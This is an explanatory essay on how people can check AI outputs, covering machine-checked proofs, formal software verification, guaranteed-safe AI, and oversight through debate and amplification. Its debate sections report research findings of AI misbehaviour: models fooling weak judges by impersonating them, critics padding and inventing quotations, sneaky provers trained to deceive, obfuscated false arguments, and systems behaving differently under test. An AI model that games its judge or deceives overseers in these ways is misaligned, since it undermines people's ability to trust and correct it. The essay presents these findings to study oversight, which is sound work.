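In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes this kind of work as part of a longer process. Someone produces a proof, verifies it and writes it up clearly. Other mathematicians then digest it, meaning they absorb it and use it in their own work. Finally, it enters the textbooks, often in a more general form and with a better proof. Tao calls this last stage *canonicalisation* and considers it the most valuable. In August 2026, three months before the Riemann proof appeared, he warned that proofs would pile up between these stages, and that a verified proof of a major result might soon appear that nobody understood well enough to explain.

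AI models can help with the writing too, but Tao finds that they often explain trivial steps at length and say too little about the interesting ones. He also worries about proofs that read too smoothly. When a human author struggles with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps through an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. If an AI model removes these signs, the proof is harder to learn from, even though it is easier to read.

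Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, thinks digestion is a poor substitute for finding and writing proofs, because mathematicians understand best what they have written up themselves. He points out that, by Tao's own account, the Jacobian digestion reported AI-generated thoughts. He compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but has only relayed the grandmasters' moves.

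This is a fair warning about the person who publishes a digestion, who may understand very little of it. It applies less to readers, who can work through the cubic equations above with a pencil and use them to find another output that no input reaches, whether a person or a machine thought of the explanation. The comparison with chess would fit readers only if they could do nothing but copy.

How much it matters that people digest a proof also depends on what they knew beforehand. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem probably has little lasting value, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem and few people will use the code. The formal check mattered more for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, since the theorem was new and they found the written proof mostly incomprehensible. As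 with Navier–Stokes, the check of the Riemann hypothesis settled a real question, and people now have to find the ideas in the proof.

Mathematicians have started working towards a proof that people can read. By the end of November, McBurnett could list a 45-page outline of the shortened Riemann proof and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that marks the steps still taken on trust. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that hundreds of mathematicians attended Thorne's talk on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December. AI models wrote much of this early material, so mathematicians still have to check that it matches the Lean code, and they are a long way from a textbook proof.

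Some institutions now ask authors to show that they understand their own results. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission for 2027 to include a video in which an author explains the work. Its organisers were concerned that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. An author could still recite an AI-written explanation, but would find it harder to rehearse answers to a live audience's questions about cases the paper does not cover.

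## How far do machine-checked guarantees reach outside mathematics?

A proof assistant can also check claims about software, such as that a program never crashes. But a program with a valid proof can still fail, either because the physical machine it runs on departs from the proof's assumptions or because the proof covers a property other than the one its users need.

### Proving that a sorting routine works

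To prove a program correct, someone first writes a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must do. An obvious but faulty specification for a routine that sorts numbers is "the output is in order", meaning that no number is larger than the one after it. An empty list is in order, so a routine that discarded its input and returned an empty list would satisfy this specification, and a proof assistant would accept a proof that it does.

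The specification also needs to require that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Here is how four possible outputs do when the input is 3, 1, 3:

| Output | In order? | Same items? |
|---|---|---|
| empty list | yes | no |
| 1, 3 | yes | no, one 3 is missing |
| 3, 1, 3 | no | yes |
| 1, 3, 3 | yes | yes |

For any list of numbers, exactly one output meets both conditions.

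A simple sorting program takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into a second list, just before the first number larger than it, or at the end if there is none. A programmer can prove that this works by showing that after every step the second list is in order and contains exactly the numbers taken so far. This is true at the start, when the second list is empty. If it is true before a step, everything in front of the new number is no larger than it and everything behind is larger, so the list is still in order and has gained only that number. When the input runs out, the second list contains all of it, in order. Longer programs need more such claims. *Program Verification* explains that the programmer attaches them to chosen points in the program and proves that each follows from the one before.

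A machine-checked proof that a sorting routine always returns the numbers it was given, in order, rules out sorting errors in lists of any length, which testing cannot do. In 2015 Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove that Java's standard sorting routine was correct and found that it could crash on certain very long lists. But a proof covers only what the specification states. A routine proved to sort correctly could still take a year to finish or send a copy of the list to a third party.

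### The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler

Proofs about real software used to take a great deal of work. seL4 is an operating-system kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant), the innermost part of the system, which controls what other programs can do. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The original proof showed that the C code does what its specification describes, but assumed that the compiler correctly translates C into processor instructions.

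In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues published a study testing C compilers on randomly generated programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results, and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

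One of these compilers was CompCert, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes as one of the first major successes of large-scale software verification. It comes with a proof, written in Rocq, that the compiled program behaves as the C program should. Yang and colleagues found errors in it, but in places the proof did not cover. One version evaluated −1 ≤ y incorrectly when y was 0 or 1 because it treated −1 as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295. That mistake was in an early translation stage outside the proof. Another error arose because the proof's model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction.

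The researchers found bugs in the optimisation stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's, which the proof did cover. By early 2011 they could no longer make the development version produce wrong code, despite spending about six years of processor time trying. Random tests can miss bugs, but the contrast with the other compilers is good evidence that the proof improved how the software behaves on real machines.

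### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for failures. Anthropic turned what these tests check into formal specifications, and Claude proved that the libraries meet them for every input up to a set size.

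EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 of the tests' entry points. They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition that the code itself tests). This guarantee applies to a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most laptops and phones use other kinds of processor, so they run different compiled code, which these proofs don't cover.

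The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). During the work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. Where it had to change the code first, the proof applies to the repaired version, so people who still run an older release have no guarantee.

"Exits normally" has the same weakness as "the output is in order". A library that did nothing would satisfy it, unless the test also examined the results. The proofs therefore do not rule out *logic bugs*, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. For example, a shop's software can charge a customer twice without crashing.

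A proof can guarantee more when someone has written down what the software should do. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. In November, Google DeepMind proved security properties of Signal, the encrypted messaging system. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes these properties, which include *forward secrecy*, meaning that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. Such properties are much closer to what users want than the absence of crashes. However, the proof covers a small program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole code library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

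### Who checks the specification?

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, foresaw that proofs would become easier to produce, and would prefer AI-written code with a proof to code written by hand. The proof checker can catch errors in the proof, but not a weak specification. If the same model writes the code, the specification and the proof, it can satisfy the checker with a specification that requires very little of the code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck as proofs get easier.

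People still have to read the specification. For Signal, about 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that someone has to trust, including the model of the processor. The company Succinct used Claude to formalise a cryptography paper, and reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that most of the human work went into the definitions and statements, through dozens of rounds of review. This work was still much easier than checking the paper's arguments by hand.

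*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that have been proved. When experts spent years on a proof, readers could assume the properties were not trivial. Other researchers also reviewed seL4 and CompCert closely, built on them, and found bugs in both. AI systems now produce proofs far too quickly for that kind of scrutiny.

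### Fetzer's objection

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof could completely guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which are causal models of those structures. The argument about the second list above proves that an algorithm sorts. Whether a particular computer prints a sorted list also depends on its circuits and power supply, which people can learn about only from experience.

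Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes the claim that nobody can ever verify a program. Suppose the specification is something that cannot be false, such as "the output is in order or it is not". A one-step proof then shows that a real program on real hardware satisfies it, so program verification is possible. But this proof gives no useful guarantee, because any program would satisfy such a specification.

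A better reply accepts that there is a gap. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) gives the example of security proofs, which typically assume that nobody can break the underlying encryption. Every such assumption needs attention, but not necessarily a formal proof. Engineers can test processors, for example, and use memory that corrects its own errors. On this view, the proof shows that *if* the machine follows the model, the output is sorted. Fetzer was right that mathematics cannot establish that the machine follows the model. But programming mistakes cause far more failures than faulty processors do, so ruling out those mistakes is worth a lot even without certainty about the hardware.

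Rare hardware faults matter more when an attacker can cause them. In 2015 Google researchers took control of a computer using *Rowhammer*, an effect in which repeatedly reading some rows of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows. Ordinary processor models omit this effect, so a proof that a program never touches certain data would remain valid even if the program's own reads changed that data.

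Some of Fetzer's defenders think the field still ignores him. The blogger egdaylight complains that researchers say "program" when they mean some other representation of it. Recent work partly answers this complaint by proving properties of the compiled instructions, so nobody has to trust a compiler. Claude's proofs, the Signal proofs, and a proof by the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 all do this. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes the Zellic and V12 proof is the first published one to cover a whole Linux program on x86, a far more common processor type than RISC-V. But as Keles points out, people must still trust the models of the processor and of Linux, which could be wrong.

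A system's surroundings can also contain something its designers didn't consider. Brian Cantwell Smith describes an American missile-warning system that mistook radar signals reflected by the rising moon for a massive Soviet attack. A proof that the software followed its specification would not have prevented the alarm, because the designers had not thought of the moon.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose to include an AI system's surroundings in the proof. A *guaranteed safe* AI system has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its environment, and a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, as long as the world model is right. The certificate can be a proof that the system never breaks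 the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does.

An invented example shows how these fit together. A warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second, and the specification is that it never touches a person while moving. In the world model, the robot starts braking half a second after detecting someone and slows by 2 metres per second every second, and people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second. The robot then covers 1 metre before braking and 1 metre while braking, which takes 1.5 seconds. A person walking towards it covers up to 2.25 metres in that time. Together they cover at most 4.25 metres, so a robot that reacts whenever someone comes within 4.5 metres always stops in time.

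If spilled oil halves the braking, the robot needs 3 metres and 2.5 seconds to stop. A person can walk 3.75 metres in that time, so 4.5 metres is no longer enough. The proof is still valid, but it relied on a world model that was wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want models to be conservative where possible. If the designers had assumed the weaker braking, they would have set the distance at 7 metres and accepted a slower robot. The specification also needs care, because a robot that never moves satisfies it, and so does one that stops in front of a fire exit.

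Their main reason for wanting such guarantees is that tests can miss dangerous behaviour, especially in a system that can recognise when it is being tested. They mention that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got past its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using models, but the engineers made bridges safer with estimates and safety margins, without proving that any bridge would stand.

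### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that engineers' predictions about physical systems are estimates, and that nobody has a proof that a drone won't crash. The team behind the Perseverance Mars lander used a formal tool to guarantee that bugs would not cause the lander's software to fail, but had no such guarantee for the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have lowered the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

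Harm to people is even harder to model. Dickson argues that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need initial data from a real body, and Google's researchers needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a brain. Some harms also lack a clear definition. For example, a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

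One commenter replied that this objection addresses a stronger claim than the proponents made. They had suggested, for example, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is a narrower task than predicting the effects of every sequence. Some proofs about the physical world also don't need an exact simulation. The proof about the warehouse robot needs only an upper limit on how fast people walk. But no such simple limit separates harmful DNA from harmless DNA, so the synthesiser's guarantee would cover the pathogens on its list and would miss new ones.

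Steve Omohundro, who with the physicist Max Tegmark has argued for provably safe systems, replied more broadly in the LessWrong comments on Dickson's essay that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be provably safe. He also pointed out that physicists already have equations for everything in ordinary experience. Another commenter objected that nobody can use these equations to predict something as familiar as water freezing without taking measurements along the way. The objection seems the stronger point for verification, because a proof needs a model that someone can calculate with, and correct fundamental laws don't provide one.

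A further objection is that some properties are hard to specify even for software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet would require a specification that lists every way the rest of the world can break. Omohundro's aim is more modest. He wants to protect software, encryption and hardware against AI attacks, and to let people use designs from an AI they don't trust when a trusted program can check the attached proof. A sceptic answered that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere else.

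Neural networks raise another difficulty, because nobody wrote their rules by hand. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned what it had learned into ordinary code, and the researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training examples. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition also has an exact specification, unlike most tasks people give AI models.

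Events since 2025 have supported Omohundro's view of what it takes to produce proofs. In the same discussion, Omohundro reported experts' predictions that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and expected many safety applications to follow. The Signal and library proofs are early examples. Work on world models has progressed more slowly. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models of their environment that people can also analyse formally. It cites methods for measuring how far such a model departs from the real environment, but presents the overall proposal as a vision. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys 163 works and warns that even a model that predicts accurately can lead to unsafe decisions, for example when the system misperceives its surroundings or misjudges its options.

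The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes AI-built, formally verified tools but denies that they can replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves. For example, Signal's proofs make it harder for an AI to read someone's messages in transit, but they can't stop the AI from persuading that person to forward them.

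## Can an incomprehensible answer be broken into steps people can judge?

Most questions people ask AI systems have no exact specification, so no proof assistant can check the answers. Someone choosing between two city transit plans has to use judgement, but may be unable to judge either plan as a whole. *Decomposition* splits such a judgement into smaller ones that a person can make. AI safety researchers have proposed two main ways to do this. In *iterated amplification*, a person combines an AI model's answers to many small questions. In *debate*, two AI models argue until they reach a point that a person can settle.

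### One question, two procedures

On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes used the question of where to go on holiday to explain how the methods differ. In iterated amplification, a person first asks smaller questions, such as which places are warm in February, what each would cost, and whether their passport will arrive in time. Copies of an AI model answer these questions, and the person combines the answers to choose a destination.

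*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) explains how the model gets good enough to help. At first it answers at random, so the person relies on what they already know, and the model learns to imitate their simplest answers. Once it can answer whether Bali is warm in February, the person can use that to answer a slightly harder question, such as which of three places has the best weather. The model then learns to answer the harder question in one step. As long as a person working with several copies of the model does better than the model alone, it has something to learn from.

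The method is meant for harder questions, such as which of two transit systems a city should build, where the results take about ten years to observe. The person might ask about usefulness, cost and risks, then split cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. So far, Christiano and colleagues have tested the method only on five kinds of puzzle, with a short program in place of the person. In one puzzle, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model must find where an item ends up after many moves. For 20 moves, the program queries the model for the item's position after ten moves, then for where ten more moves would take an item from that position. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on tens of millions of correct answers, although the researchers consulted the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle. They point out that these experiments did not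 test whether people can split up real questions.

Debate handles the holiday question differently, by following a single line of argument. In an example from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge therefore never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough counter to Alaska.

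All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only questions that have a certificate. In a small experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing pixels to a third program that acted as judge. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But these debaters could not lie about a pixel's colour, whereas debaters arguing about a passport service could lie about the service.

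In both methods, the splitting happens during training. A user of the finished model gets an answer without the steps and has to trust that the training worked.

### One error in 1,000 steps

A long argument can be likely to contain an error even when each step is almost certainly right. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each is independently right with probability 0.999, the probability that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Checking a sample of the steps doesn't help much. If exactly one step is wrong and a judge checks 50 at random, the chance of finding it is 5%. For a 95% chance, the judge would have to check 950. Proof kernels and tablebase checkers avoid this problem by checking every step, but a person can't do that.

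Sampling works much better when an argument's conclusion can hold despite a few errors. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, a judge who checks 50 steps at random will find an error in more than 99% of the arguments that fail.

An opponent who knows where the error is can point to it, and the judge then checks one step instead of 1,000. An opponent who can only tell which half of the argument contains the error can still find it by choosing that half, then the half of that half that contains it, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 steps, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

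Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16. There are actually six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. In each round she has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts have to add up to her previous total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob chooses that half for the next round:

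| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her counts for the halves | Correct counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 15 = 3 × 5. A dispute about the primes up to a million would take 20 rounds. But Bob has to know the correct counts, and for very large ranges nobody can work them out.

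### Early experiments with people

The research organisation Ought studied decomposition, which it called *factored cognition*. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as a person splitting a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. In one of Ought's experiments, people judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each person saw only one step of an argument, without the review. They caught some of the false claims but often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which is a serious problem if one bad step can invalidate an argument.

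*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2021) applied decomposition to whole novels. A version of GPT-3 summarised short sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, until it had one summary of the whole book. People trained it by writing and comparing summaries at each stage, which they could do quickly without having read the book. The results were sensible, but matched the quality of human-written summaries for only about 5% of books. One weakness of this design is that an early summary may leave out a detail that seems trivial in chapter 2 but matters in chapter 30, and nobody working on the later summaries can put it back.

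### A flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics problems and found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater might make a vague statement and later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. To prevent this, they let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. But they could not stop what *Debate update* calls *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the argument contains an error but neither can find it.

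A false argument can be split into steps that can each be checked, yet an opponent who knows it is false may not know which step is wrong. Lucas proved that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice had argued against him that it is prime. If a number is not prime, it has a factor no larger than its square root, here about 12.1 billion. Alice could divide the numbers from 2 to that square root into 1,000 equal blocks and claim that no block contains a factor. Exactly one of her 1,000 claims would be false, but Lucas could not have said which. A judge who fully checked 50 random blocks would have a 5% chance of finding the error. After Cole found the factor 193,707,721, anyone could have pointed to the 16th block.

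Barnes and Christiano give a similar example with a 617-digit number, though they doubt it would fool anyone in practice. A judge could learn that factors are much harder to find than to rule out by other tests, so the failure to find one means little. Their physics examples had no such warning sign, and they describe a general recipe for producing such examples. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that nobody in the debate can settle, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false, so exactly one is false. The debater can then split both claims again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

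The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because an honest argument can also be long, and an opponent can insist that it contains an error even when every step the judge checks holds up. One honest argument about physics had reached about 30 questions with less than half of it written out. To side with the honest debater, judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. A commenter on their post suggested that the honest debater could argue that the opponent's whole approach was suspicious. That may sometimes work, but an expert's suspicion often comes from having solved many similar problems, and is hard to justify to a layperson.

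Debaters could write out the full argument in advance, so that an honest debater can point to any sentence that lacks support. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) developed protocols in which an honest debater always succeeds with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more. But their approach requires the full argument, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation an AI can do quickly may become impossibly long when broken into steps people can judge.

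### Estimating the risk of error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job from finding the error to estimating probabilities. Alice, the prover, still splits up her claim, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks one part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that part. In the last round, a person judges one small claim. Alice earns points in proportion to the errors she exposes in Bob's estimates.

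Suppose Alice divides her 1,000 blocks into ten groups of 100, and neither debater knows which group contains the factor. Bob gives each group a 90% chance of containing none. Alice picks a group. If it contains none, as is likely, Bob's estimate is off by 10 percentage points. She divides that group into ten parts, and he gives each a 99% chance. In the next round he says 99.9%, which is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice earns very little.

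Bob can think each step is very likely to be right and still reject the whole argument, because he also estimates how the errors are related. If 1,000 steps each have a 99.9% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the argument has a 37% chance of being right. If exactly one of those steps must be wrong, the chance is zero.

Bob could use the same tactic against a correct argument in which every step matters. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that are *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts only slightly affect the conclusion. More precisely, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε, for some small number ρ. A chain of 1,000 necessary steps has ρ = 1,000, because any one error breaks it. Now suppose a claim is true if most studies of a drug support it, and two-thirds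 do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is only 4.

The guarantee has other conditions. Alice must be able to answer every question she splits the problem into. Each split must have few parts, because the work needed for Bob's estimates grows exponentially with the number of parts. People must also judge the final small claims correctly. Even then, Bob's success against a dishonest Alice is an average over many questions, and his strategy may depend on hers. (The paper's first version had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and corrected by changing the definition of stability.) If Alice can't find a stable way to split up a true claim, the protocol rejects it, giving up some completeness to stay sound. It therefore still can't verify claims that depend on the long, delicate arguments that made obfuscation a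 problem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem, with a guarantee that holds for each question rather than on average. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a part of it to examine. Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 papers support her claim, which is true if at least 50 do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one of those at random. If she says only 50 papers support it, a single error could overturn the claim, so Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

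If each paper in turn depends on 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 more, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. A single debate would then have at least about a one in 64 chance of catching a lie, and about 300 debates would catch it 99% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. To do much better, researchers would have to use some knowledge of how people's answers to different questions are related.

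### Do debates help real judges?

These theorems assume that people judge the small claims correctly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested whether debate helps them do so, in an experiment with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the main experiment, the share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser produced no improvement, though it argued for the wrong answer in half of the prepared sessions.

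The gain is encouraging, but the accuracy after the debate is low, since a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges being right after the debate, and guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The judges started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. The debates corrected some misconceptions, but this is not good evidence that people can reliably judge a dispute between experts. When other AI models judged the debates, the results were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance.

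The style of an argument also affects who wins a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. The researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to include jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an emphasis on first impressions. The rewrites moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average rewrite of this kind probably has a smaller effect. But training debaters to win would similarly select for whatever sways the judge.

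In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic to oppose it, the model learned to fool the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Adding a critic largely prevented this. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, whereas without it accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. It won almost every debate by writing more until the researchers limited the length of its critiques, and it made up quotations when the judge was even weaker.

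In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) identify conditions under which a critic helps weaker judges assess strong models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. In three of five pairings of model and judge, a critic improved the judge's scores for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 percentage points. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two, neither condition held and the critic made no difference.

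A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds had no measurable effect. One critique takes little effort, which makes this result useful, but the experiment provides little support for the long, narrowing debates the theory describes. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) offers some evidence that a second layer of critique can help. An AI model answered 46.1% of a set of Chinese mathematics exam questions correctly. People who critiqued its answers were right 53.1% of the time, and people who critiqued its critiques were right 56.3% of the time. The second layer added only about three points, and people were still wrong nearly half the time.

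A model trained with better judgements could still be unsafe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what else an argument for safety would have to show, using the example of an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It would have to show that doing well in debates means the agent is mostly honest, that the agent stays honest in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The last condition is similar to stability, because an agent that is right 99.9% of the time can safely do 1,000 tasks only if no single mistake is disastrous.

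### Training models to write checkable answers

People can judge the steps of an answer only if the steps are clearly written. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write clearly through a game between three models. A small *verifier* learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A *helpful* prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a *sneaky* prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. The researchers repeat the process so that the verifier keeps learning from the sneaky prover's latest solutions.

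As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The same process taught one model to be clear and another to be deceptive, so a clear style is not enough to show that a solution is honest. Greater clarity also came with a loss of accuracy, the legibility tax, which Kim and Lee later nearly avoided.

Requiring visible steps can also make answers worse. Kenton and colleagues had their producer write short, numbered steps, without a critic. Its accuracy peaked lower than before, then fell quickly. They suspect the format took capacity away from the mathematics. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. They built a display that listed the task's requirements and the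 agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Can the parts be right and the whole wrong?

Critics of decomposition can object that some qualities of an answer can't be judged one part at a time. Suppose an AI model proposes a bus network in 30 parts, and two of the new routes need the same 20 drivers at eight in the morning. Someone judging each part separately would approve both routes, but the network can't run. Checking for clashes between parts takes a lot of work, because 30 parts form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

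Debate partly answers this objection. An opponent who notices the clash can point to the two routes, and the judge only has to look at the drivers' timetable. A flaw in the whole plan often becomes a small, checkable claim once someone finds it. Showing that the plan is sound is harder, because it requires ruling out clashes everywhere. If the opponent finds none, how much the judge can trust the plan depends on how well the opponent searched.

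Barnes and Christiano ran into a related problem, where an argument could mislead even though every statement in it was true. They added a question to each round about which conclusion the answers best supported, so that the honest debater could challenge the inference. Combining the answers then becomes another step, which helps if a person can judge it. For the transit plan, that step would be weighing cost against usefulness, and people may disagree about that even if they accept every figure.

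*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. An AI model split questions into subtasks, people helped with the subtasks where its confidence was low, and the model combined the answers. On the questions where the model's confidence had been lowest, this method was more accurate than unaided people by 25 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 10 points for factual searches. It made no difference for three sets of questions about detecting deception, but each of those sets supplied only about ten questions, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

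The researchers' explanation is plausible, though. The subtasks covered what a conversation was about, not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. Each message can be accurate and each action reasonable while together they serve a hidden purpose. To catch that, somebody has to work out what the whole sequence is for, which the person could not do in the first place.

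## Can an output be judged by what happens when it is used?

A city can run a new bus network for a month and see whether the buses arrive, even if nobody could judge the plan on paper. Since the 1990s, engineers have accepted some designs they cannot explain because the designs worked when tested. How much they learn from a test depends on how closely it matches the conditions of use and on whether they measure what they care about.

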